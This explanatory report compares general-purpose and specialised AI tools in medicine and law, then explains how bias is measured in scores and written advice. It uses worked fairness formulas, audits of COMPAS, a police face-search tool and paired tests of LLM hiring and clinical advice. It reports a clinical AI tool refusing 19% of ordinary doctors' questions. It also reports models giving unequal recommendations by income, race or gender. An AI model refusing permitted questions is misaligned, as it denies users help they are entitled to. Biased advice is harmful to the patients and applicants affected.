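The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Across the five measures, tau averaged 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. A judge that put OpenEvidence first would score at least 0, even if it reversed the doctors' order for the other three, so GPT-5.5 cannot have put OpenEvidence first on every measure. Pooling the three judges did not solve the problem, since the combined rankings had an average tau of −0.07.

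### Medicine: the study with the opposite result

Four days before OpenEvidence began emailing its survey, Nature Medicine published a study by Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues, most of them at NYU Langone Health in New York. Its title was *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, describes its three tests:

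- 500 questions from MedQA, in the style of the US medical licensing exam.
- 500 tasks from HealthBench, a public set of health questions with marking criteria written by physicians.
- 100 real questions that doctors had put to a GPT system at NYU Langone. Twelve physicians marked the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them.

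| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Real questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The third test is the most informative. According to Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026), peer reviewers had objected that general models train on the answers to the two public question sets, and a panel of three AI models had done the marking. The NYU team responded by adding the real questions.

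UpToDate Expert AI refused to answer 19% of those questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. Refusals could explain much of its low score. If every refusal received the lowest mark, its remaining answers averaged about 3.7, as good as the best general model. If refusals scored higher, for instance because a refusal is safe, they explain less of the gap.

The doctors' safety ratings did not differ significantly between systems, but in written comments they often mentioned incomplete content and safety-relevant omissions in OpenEvidence's answers. Doctors in the other study rated OpenEvidence the most complete of the four systems.

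### Why the medical studies conflict

| | Feng and colleagues | NYU study |
|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | OpenEvidence users, with some from HealthBench | Users of a hospital's GPT system, plus MedQA and HealthBench |
| Graders | 149 physicians, matched by specialty | 12 physicians for the real questions, AI models for the public sets |
| Measure | Preference between two answers | Marks for each answer separately |
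| General models | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Disputed interest | OpenEvidence ran the survey | OpenEvidence alleges that the researchers had a competing product |

No single difference between the studies explains their conflicting results. Both used HealthBench questions, but the doctors preferred OpenEvidence on those too, while the AI panel put it at least 14 points behind every general model, so the source of the questions can't be the whole explanation. The use of AI graders can't be either, since physicians marked the answers to NYU's real questions and still favoured the general models. New versions of GPT and Claude don't explain the conflict, because both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranked ahead of OpenEvidence in one and behind it in the other. OpenEvidence may have improved between the two tests, but it has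 no public version number, so outsiders can't check.

The source of the questions probably still explains part of the difference. Doctors choose a tool to suit the question. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up simple facts such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. Questions collected from either kind of tool are therefore likely to suit that tool. The HealthBench results fit this explanation, as OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 14 points there, compared with 25 on questions from its own users.

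A third study shows how much a system's ranking can change with the task. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten systems on Chinese-language questions, using an automated grader. OpenEvidence came first, with 45% of the available points, on 365 cases built from real laboratory reports, where the system had to work out what the problem was. It came seventh, with 36%, on 852 written scenarios that stated the question. Another medical system, Baichuan-M4, came first on the scenarios and second on the laboratory cases. OpenEvidence was the only system the researchers used through its website, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the others.

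Marking rules also favour different kinds of answer. A longer answer is more likely to include the items on a checklist, and Zhao and colleagues found that two models earned more points when told to write in detail. In the legal study by Magesh and colleagues, one false statement failed the whole answer, so length was a disadvantage. The same set of short, cautious answers could therefore score worse than a competing tool's under a checklist but better under the legal study's rule.

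### Who runs the comparison

OpenEvidence has asked Nature Medicine to retract the NYU study. The company says the researchers had asked for access to its API to power an in-house medical AI, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Oermann told Spichak that the team stands by its results and disclosed its relevant interests as the rules require. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the NYU researchers suggest hospitals develop their own language models. A possible competing product is therefore relevant, but it does not show that the doctors' marks were wrong.

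Access to the data would help settle such disputes. Feng and colleagues published their questions, answers and ratings, so anyone can have other doctors grade the same answers. The NYU team published its marking criteria and sample questions, but had not released the full set when the conflict between the two studies' results emerged.

Some sellers run the comparison themselves. Thomson Reuters, which stayed out of the Vals study, announced in July 2026 that its new model, Thomson, performed competitively with Claude Opus 4.8 and better than GPT-5.5. Hron and Schwarz, who lead technology and AI research at the company, report this in *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (2026). A supplier that tests its own model can choose the tests and decide whether to publish the results.

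A seller can also test only its rivals. Saturn, a British company, sells AI software to more than 750 financial advice firms. Its *Artificial Authority* (2026), published in September, tested 18 general models on 121 questions about matters such as pensions, tax and debt, asking each question five times. Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026) reports that the 17 models still in use were wrong 57% of the time on average, and 88% of the time on hard questions. The best, Claude Opus 5, passed 61% of the time.

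An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. At least 55% of the failures were incomplete answers. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures, or about 3.5% of all answers. That is still a serious problem for someone planning a pension, but it is far lower than the overall failure rate of more than half. Randall reports no score for Saturn's own product or for human advisers, so the test can't show that a specialised tool would do better.

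### Which differences recur

Better sources are the most consistent advantage of specialised tools. The legal products had better sources than ChatGPT and were equally accurate, and OpenEvidence's largest lead in the doctors' main comparison was in source quality. The advantage is weaker when the answer depends on very recent information that a closed database may not yet contain.

Some specialised tools, particularly those that search a narrow collection, leave more questions unanswered than general models do. UpToDate Expert AI and Ask Practical Law AI both left far more unanswered than the general models tested beside them. This is not true of every specialised tool, since in the Vals study ChatGPT failed to find documents more often than Alexi or Counsel Stack failed for any reason. Users can see when a tool refuses to answer, but they may not notice when it answers confidently from general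 knowledge because it found no source.

Neither specialised tools nor general chat systems consistently give more accurate or complete answers. *Battle of the Bots* tested 15 AI tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections, and OpenEvidence, a specialised tool, shared the top places with Microsoft Copilot, a general system.

In medicine, the evidence on balance suggests that specialised tools make fewer serious errors than general chat systems. The four clinical tools in the NOHARM study by Wu and colleagues had the lowest rates of potentially severe harm. The NYU study found no significant difference in safety, but it used only 100 real questions and could easily have missed a difference.

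A buyer can get a more useful answer by testing both kinds of system on the same sample of its own questions and having blinded graders count wrong answers, omissions and refusals separately. The sample should include questions that staff currently ask a general chat system as well as those they ask a specialised tool.

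## How is bias measured when a tool gives a score or a yes-or-no answer?

Testers can look for group disparities by calculating a tool's results separately for each sex, age group or ethnic group. Deciding which results to compare is harder, because a tool can treat two groups equally by one reasonable measure and very unequally by another. Some of these conflicts are unavoidable if the condition the tool looks for is more common in one group.

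### The main measures

The simplest measure compares how often a tool selects people from each group, for example for a job interview.

selection rate = people selected ÷ people assessed

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a recruitment tool recommends 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.21 ÷ 0.30, or 0.70. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination, and New York City's audit law for hiring tools uses the same ratio. The ratio addresses the complaint that a tool passes over one group too often. It is easy to calculate because it needs no reference standard, but for the same reason it can't show whether the tool chose the right people. A tool that recommended the best-qualified men and a random selection of women could have a perfect ratio of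 1.

Other measures compare errors among people whose true status is the same:

miss rate = true cases left unflagged ÷ all true cases = 1 − sensitivity

false-alarm rate = non-cases flagged ÷ all non-cases = 1 − specificity

The false negative and false positive rates measure how often the tool makes the errors that the people affected would complain about, such as missing a patient's cancer or wrongly labelling a defendant dangerous. If both rates are the same in every group, the tool has what *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls error rate balance.

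A judge or doctor who uses the tool may care more about whether a result means the same thing for everyone. A tool has predictive parity if its positive predictive value is equal across groups. It is equally calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to have the condition, regardless of group. If 60% of men with a score of 7 reoffend but only 40% of women do, a judge who treats every 7 alike will be too harsh on women.

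Equal calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. Suppose a tool's probabilities are all correct and it flags everyone with a risk above 50%. If most of the men it flags have a risk near 60% and most of the women it flags have a risk near 90%, its flags will be right far more often for women.

### Why the measures conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the supplier, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Flores and colleagues found that it was well calibrated for both groups. Chouldechova showed that these findings are compatible, and that the disparity ProPublica found largely follows from predictive parity.

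The proof needs only the definitions. In a group where a share p of people are true cases, correct flags make up p × sensitivity of the group. False alarms make up (1 − p) × FPR, where FPR is the false-alarm rate. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, so the ratio of false alarms to correct flags is (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Therefore:

(1 − p) × FPR ÷ (p × sensitivity) = (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

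Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

If a tool has the same PPV and sensitivity for two groups, their false-alarm rates can differ only through p/(1 − p), where p is the prevalence in each group. The group with the higher prevalence must then have the higher false-alarm rate, unless the tool raises no false alarms.

For example, a tool could have a PPV of 0.6 and a sensitivity of 0.75 in two groups of 1,000 people:

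| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 40% |
| True cases flagged | 150 of 200 | 300 of 400 |
| Non-cases flagged | 100 of 800 | 200 of 600 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| Miss rate | 25% | 25% |
| False-alarm rate | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Selection rate | 25% | 50% |

A healthy person in group B is 2.7 times as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy person in group A. The supplier could lower group B's rate to group A's 12.5%, but another measure would have to change. Keeping the PPV at 60% would mean cutting sensitivity in group B to 28% and missing about 288 of its 400 true cases. Keeping sensitivity at 75% would require a tool that separates cases from non-cases better in group B. The PPV in group B would then rise to 80%, so a flagged person there would be more likely to be a true case than a flagged person in group A.

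In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and sensitivity were equal for both groups, the identity would give a false-alarm rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black defendants who reoffended than of white defendants who did, which widens the gap. Chouldechova found large differences in error rates even at the higher threshold preferred by critics, who said ProPublica had set the high-risk threshold too low.

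### Which measure should decide?

Flores and colleagues argued for calibration, an established test of fairness in educational and psychological testing. Northpointe argued for predictive parity. Both took the point of view of the person reading the result, who wants a flag to be equally reliable for everyone. ProPublica took the point of view of people who would not have reoffended and had the most to lose from a high score.

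Chouldechova treats fairness as a social and ethical question, not a purely statistical one, and looks at what happens to people after the tool flags them. If a flag in the example above added 12 months to a sentence, people who would not reoffend would serve an average of 1.5 extra months in group A and 4 in group B. That is a serious harm even though the flags are equally reliable for both groups. When a flag brings help, such as a place on a support programme, a false alarm does the person little harm and unequal miss rates matter more.

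Equal selection rates suit employment and university admissions, where the law or an employer's policy may call for them. Chouldechova finds them hard to justify for predicting reoffending. They would be a poor goal for most medical tools too, since a disease may really be more common in one group.

Looking at consequences is probably the most useful approach for a buyer, because it focuses on the error that does the most damage in that job. As with severity weights, the buyer should choose the measure before seeing results, and suppliers should publish the counts behind it for each group (correct flags, misses, false alarms and correctly unflagged cases). These counts are enough to calculate every measure except calibration, which also requires the scores.

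### When the reference standard is biased

All these measures except the selection rate compare the tool with a reference standard. If that standard is less accurate for one group, a tool can match it perfectly and still be biased.

The best-known case is a tool that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found that it predicted the cost of a patient's care as a substitute for need. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on their care than on that of equally ill white patients, and the tool gave them lower scores.

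Testing the tool's predictions against actual costs would not have revealed the problem. Suppose two groups are equally ill, but patients in one cost $10,000 a year and patients in the other, who struggle to get appointments, cost $6,000. A tool that predicts every cost exactly and offers help above $8,000 would make no errors when tested against cost, but it would miss everyone in the second group, who need help just as much.

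Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity by comparing the scores with how ill patients were. Correcting it would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, a figure that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the researchers studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre and warned that the results might not apply elsewhere. They later developed a corrected version that was fairer and more accurate.

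Researchers have since built this lesson into their checks. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a question about whether what a model predicts is an appropriate substitute for patients' needs or outcomes. Medical societies have also been removing race from clinical formulas. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* describes a 2023 decision by an American Thoracic Society panel to stop considering race when interpreting lung tests. Removing race would not have fixed the cost-based tool, which disadvantaged Black patients without using race explicitly. Routine testing has developed more slowly. In 2024, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* found no agreed quantitative method for checking whether tools in use produce biased results.

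The COMPAS figures may have a similar weakness. They come from criminal records, which cover only the offences police learned about. If police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, the reoffending rates of 51% and 39% are distorted, and choosing a different fairness measure cannot correct them.

Testers can sometimes get a better standard by waiting. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography AI on scans of 115,973 women in the UK's National Health Service. They counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed over the 39 months after each scan, including those that radiologists had missed at the time. By this standard, the AI's sensitivity was 54%, compared with 44% for the first radiologist to read each scan. The AI's sensitivity was 91% when they counted only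 cancers found at screening. If radiologists miss more cancers in one group of women, the narrower standard would hide the AI's misses in that group too.

### An audit of a police face-search tool

UK police use software from Cognitec to compare an image of an unknown person, often from CCTV, with about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software returns photographs whose similarity to the image is above a chosen threshold.

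The most detailed audit of this tool is the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly recruited from agencies for actors and extras, with some police cadets. It searched for them in a database of about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer. In 3,914 others it did not, so any result was a false match. The false-match columns below give the share of those 3,914 searches that returned at least one person:

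| Threshold | True matches found | False matches, everyone | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

The false-match rate also varied by age. At a threshold of 0.80, it was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

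The threshold affects how large the disparity looks. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.80 reduced the difference in false match rates between Black and white women from 57 percentage points to 10, but increased the ratio from about 5 to about 100. A critic could accurately quote the ratio and a supplier the difference, so an audit should always give the rates themselves. At 0.90 there were no false matches in any group, but the groups still differed in missed matches. The tool found 98% of true matches for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers.

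A false match harms someone in the database, usually a person of the same sex and ethnicity as the one police are looking for, so how often police search for each group also matters. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would appear in false matches at a threshold of 0.70 if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. White men would make up 29% of the top-ranked false matches and Black women 9%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of searches can matter more than bias in the algorithm. But white men accounted for about 69% of the arrests in its figures and Black women for 1%. Relative to arrests, Black women would still be about 20 times as likely as white men to appear as a false match.

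Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced it. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month. It is hard to tell how many useful leads the police lost under the higher threshold. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of true matches, but CCTV images are often much worse than the photographs in that test, so the real loss could have been larger.

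The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use, but the Home Office says the tool finds over 99% of true matches at the police setting. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of roughly 0.80 or below, where the disparity is large.

The audit may not reflect current performance exactly. The police database is about 100 times the size of the test database, so each search has many more chances of a false match at the same threshold. The police were also using an old version of the software, and Cognitec told Biometric Update that later upgrades had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant demographic variation.

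It also relies on trained staff and investigators to check every match. Police inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know they had to make further enquiries before acting, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

### How many people each group needs

A large test can still include very few people from a particular group, and only true cases count toward sensitivity. If a tool finds 34 of 40 true cases in one group, its measured sensitivity is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 93%. With 400 true cases and the same measured sensitivity, the interval would be about 81% to 88%. Comparing two groups takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 85% and 75%, a tester needs about 250 true cases in each group. If 2% of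 people have the condition, the tester needs to test about 12,500 people per group.

Even the breast-screening study was too small for some comparisons. Kelly and colleagues checked whether the AI's sensitivity could be more than five percentage points below the first radiologist's in any group. Among women from the most deprived tenth of areas, the AI's sensitivity was seven points higher, but the interval ran from 10 points lower to 24 points higher, so they could not rule out a shortfall of more than five points. That group had 2,192 women, but at the study's average cancer rate only about 38 of them would have had cancer. The researchers reported no systematic disparities, which is a fair summary for the larger groups, but the study provides little evidence about the smallest ones.

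Failing to find a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that a tool treats groups equally. The National Physical Laboratory counts a tool as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Taken alone, that rule would reward a supplier for running a small test. A better approach is to decide how large a gap would be acceptable and check whether the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity*, a study of a research model that detects lung disease from X-rays, did this for 54 comparisons between groups. Thirteen showed a significant difference, none showed equality to within five points, and the other 41 were inconclusive.

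Testing many groups also produces false discoveries. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level is 64%. *Breaking the silence*, a study of a fracture-detection tool in 246 patients, reports an accuracy of 96% in women and 89% in men, with a p-value of 0.033. That was one of at least five comparisons, so the result justifies another test on new patients but doesn't yet prove a disparity.

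Ontario's Document Verification Service shows that a buyer may not question a small test. Residents will use the service to prove their identity online by taking a live video, which the software checks with facial recognition. The Auditor General of Ontario found that the supplier had tested the service on 214 people. In its own 2022 report, the supplier called this group "too small" and not diverse enough to represent Canadians, but the ministry responsible did not challenge the test. A 2023 test of whether the software could detect fake faces included only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70.

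If an ethnic group made up 5% of the 214 people, it would have had about 11 members. Even if the software had recognised all 11, its true failure rate for that group could have been as high as 24%. People it wrongly rejected could face delays in getting government services, which may in future include social assistance. When the auditors finished their work in November 2025, the ministry had no plan for more representative testing or for monitoring bias after launch. The ministry has since told the auditors that it adopted a phased launch with more diverse testers, and that people can prove their identity in person instead.

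### Intersecting groups and missing data

Measuring errors separately by sex and by ethnicity can hide which group a tool serves worst. In the police audit, the false-match rate at a threshold of 0.80 was 3.8% for women and 5.5% for Black people, but it was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. An audit that reported only the separate figures would have overstated the risk to Black men and understated the risk to Black women.

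Dividing people into smaller groups leaves fewer in each. The audit had 60 Black women, so the interval around their 9.9% rate runs from about 5% to 15%. Splitting them into four age groups would leave about 15 in each, and the National Physical Laboratory did not report results for these smaller groups. Young Black women may well have the highest rate, since rates were high for both young people and Black women, but the published figures can't confirm it. More photographs of the same people would not solve the problem. The volunteers averaged nearly ten searches each in the false-match test, and treating every search as independent would have made the interval for Black women less than half as wide as it should be.

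Testers often don't know, or don't publish, which groups people belong to. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies of commercial radiology tools. Only 77 gave both results and patient numbers for any sex, age or ethnic group, and only 8 did so by race or ethnicity. Neither more recent studies nor those without manufacturer funding were significantly more likely to report results by group.

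Without those results, a reader can work out only how bad a group's sensitivity could be:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ the group's share of true cases

Walston and colleagues apply this to a chest X-ray tool with an average sensitivity of 84%. If women made up 47% of the true cases, sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. For a group that made up 14% of the true cases, sensitivity could be zero. These are extreme possibilities, not estimates, but an overall figure can't rule them out.

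People with missing data may also differ from everyone else. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* compared screening by two human readers with screening in which AI replaced one of them. Among women whose records did not specify their ethnicity, sensitivity was six points lower with AI. The interval ran from 13 points lower to about one point higher, so the difference may be due to chance, but an audit that excluded these women would have missed this possible difference entirely.

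Some researchers guess the missing group data. The lung disease study inferred ethnicity from surnames, which tends to make disparities look smaller. Suppose a tool's sensitivity is 90% for one group and 70% for another, and a fifth of the people assigned to each group belong to the other. The measured sensitivities would be 86% and 74%, so the gap would appear to be 12 points instead of 20. The police audit asked people directly, which avoids this error, though some people will prefer not to answer.

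Before signing a contract, buyers can ask suppliers for evidence of how a tool performs for particular groups. When Supply Ontario chose its AI scribes, it asked bidders only to describe how they controlled bias, and made the answers worth 10 of 530 points. A paired test, in which speakers with different accents read the same script, could show how often a scribe mishears patients with a particular accent, which a description can't. Supply Ontario has agreed to require bias test results in future purchases.

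## How is bias measured when a tool writes advice?

When a tool writes free text, testers often measure bias with a paired test. They give the tool two versions of the same case that differ in one personal attribute, such as the patient's sex, and compare the answers. They use this method because free text may have no score or flag to compare between groups, and real men and women come with different problems, which makes it difficult to compare the advice they receive.

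The method comes from research on job discrimination, in which economists sent employers matched applications under different names. In a 2004 experiment, applications with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026).

### How a paired test works

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a tool recommends scans more readily for rich patients than for poor ones. It could test this in five steps:

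1. Testers take 500 real cases and remove anything that reveals the patient's income.
2. They write two versions of each case. Version A describes a patient with a high income and version B a patient with a low income, and every other word is the same.
3. They put each version to the tool several times, in a new conversation each time.
4. People who can't see which version an answer belongs to record whether it recommends a scan.
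5. The testers count the cases in which only one of the two versions led to a scan.

Step 3 includes repeat runs because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If the advice differs in 40 of the 500 cases between two runs of version A, a similar number of differences between A and B is not by itself a sign of bias. But random changes should go in both directions about equally often, so a lopsided split is still evidence of bias.

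Running each version five times and taking the majority answer reduces this noise. The five runs don't count as five cases, since they all concern the same patient.

### Is the gap larger than chance?

The results for the 500 pairs might look like this:

| | B: scan | B: no scan |
|---|---|---|
| A: scan | 208 | 30 |
| A: no scan | 12 | 250 |

The tool recommended a scan for 238 high-income patients (47.6%) and 220 low-income ones (44.0%), so the gap is 3.6 percentage points. It comes entirely from the 42 pairs in which the two versions got different advice. If income made no difference, those pairs should split roughly evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

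McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

where b is the number of pairs favouring only version A and c the number favouring only version B. Here it is 18² ÷ 42, or 7.7. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in about 5% of tests, and one as high as 7.7 in less than 1%. (Some researchers, including Gao and colleagues, subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 6.9 here and the same conclusion.) The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1.1 to 6.1 points.

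The same gap would be much weaker evidence if the tool's answers varied more. If 118 pairs favoured only A and 100 favoured only B, the gap would still be 3.6 points, but the statistic would be only 1.5. Chance would produce a gap that large more than a fifth of the time.

Pairing makes the test far more sensitive. If the hospital had compared 500 rich patients with 500 different poor patients and found the same two rates, the interval would have run from about −3 to +10 points, which is compatible with no difference.

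### Medical advice and care records

In the largest paired test in medicine, published in Nature Medicine in April 2025, Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases. They repeated each case with 32 different patient backgrounds, keeping the clinical details the same, and the models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, reports in *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* that the models were more likely to recommend a CT or MRI scan for high-income patients and to advise no further testing for low-income patients.

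The models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they made mental health recommendations for LGBTQIA+ subgroups six to seven times as often as for other groups. It also reports that the differences had no basis in clinical reasoning or guidelines and appeared in all nine models. Prompting reduced the bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*.

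When the advice differs within a pair, testers can't tell which version got the wrong advice without a reference standard for each case. The models may have recommended too many scans for rich patients, too few for poor ones, or both. The study also tested models rather than a product that emergency departments use.

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used 617 real descriptions of older people's care needs, written by social workers in London. Rickman made a copy of each with the person's gender swapped and had four models summarise both versions. Summaries by Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model, did not differ significantly by gender on any measure.

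Summaries by Gemma, Google's model from the same year, did differ by gender. They used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and 18 of their 19 uses of "disabled" described men. In one pair of summaries, the man had delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Rickman checked whether the models had invented the men's extra diagnoses and found almost no fabrications, so the women's summaries had omitted details. Social services allocate care by need, and a reader could easily conclude that the man needed more. Rickman did not test whether care workers would act on the difference, and again tested models rather than a product.

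The study also shows how the marking can go wrong. Rickman considered three programs that rate how positive a text is, and dropped one because it gave different ratings to the male and female versions of the same original record. Anyone who uses an LLM judge to code advice should run the same check. The ratings from the other two programs barely correlated (0.09), so the word counts are more informative than the ratings.

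Rickman found no gender bias in Llama 3, but this result is slightly uncertain because Rickman also used Llama 3 to tidy the records and swap the genders. That could have produced texts that Llama 3 happens to summarise consistently. Rickman excluded pairs whose sentences differed in length, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) recommends having one model write the test cases and a model from a different family judge them.

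Results vary by task as well as by model. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that one, Qwen, more often suggested transferring uninsured patients and rated women's need for pain medication lower.

### Job applications

Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, matched to real US job advertisements. The two profiles in a pair were identical except for a distinctively Black or distinctively white name, and the model answered yes or no to a telephone interview. A second comparison varied gender. In this selection of the results, a positive gap favours white or male candidates:

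| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (could be chance) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (could be chance) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, produced a yes for only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named candidate in 443. Of the 13 later models, none significantly favoured white names and nine significantly favoured Black names, although two of those nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. A supplier could therefore reverse the direction of a hiring product's bias just by replacing its model.

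The direction of bias may also depend on the decision. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 1% to 2.8%, whereas most models from 2024 onwards had favoured women in the interview test. An employer that uses a tool for both screening and pay should test each use separately.

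Different measures of bias can give conflicting results even for one decision. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, ranked 100 invented candidates for five jobs and added signals of attributes such as age or disability. Changes in the candidates' scores and in who made the shortlist stayed within the limits the researchers had set, but two measures of the ranking gave borderline results. One of those results was for the neutral version, which had no attribute added, so a borderline result can arise even when there is nothing to be biased about.

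None of these three studies tested a named hiring product. Gao et al. and Keita et al. used models directly, and Yashwant et al. built a system to resemble commercial ones.

### Accents and dialects

Commercial products have had more testing on speech. *Three Ambient Listening Systems in Simulated Dutch-Language Multispeaker and Multidialect Clinical Encounters* (Hoekman, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI scribes on sale in the Netherlands by playing them acted consultations. Each of two medical specialties had one recording in standard Dutch and another with the same content in which the patient spoke Gronings, a regional dialect. Clinicians scored each section of the scribes' notes from 1 to 5.

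The dialect notes averaged 3.77 and the standard ones 3.98. The median was 4.2 for both, so the lower average probably reflects a few sections that scored badly rather than a general decline, though those sections are still a problem for the patients concerned. But with only two dialect recordings and no significance tests, the gap could easily come from chance differences between recordings.

A much larger gap appears in a study of home-care patients by Zolnoori and colleagues, which *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* describes. It measured the word error rate of a general transcription service from Amazon:

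word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

The median was 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients. The patients said different things, so this was not a paired test, and accent may not account for the whole gap. The service is a commercial product that transcribes but does not write notes.

Transcription errors matter because a scribe writes its note from the transcript. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) cites an argument that these errors most affect people with speech disorders, psychiatric conditions or non-native accents. Most published tests would not detect this difference because, according to *Beyond Time Saved*, they mainly cover English-speaking patients in straightforward consultations.

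### Objections to paired tests

Some attributes should change the advice. A 30-year-old woman with abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test and a man does not, so giving both the same advice would be a mistake. Rickman excluded records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts for this reason. To keep such cases, testers can ask clinicians to decide before the test whether the attribute should matter in each case and what advice is right for each version.

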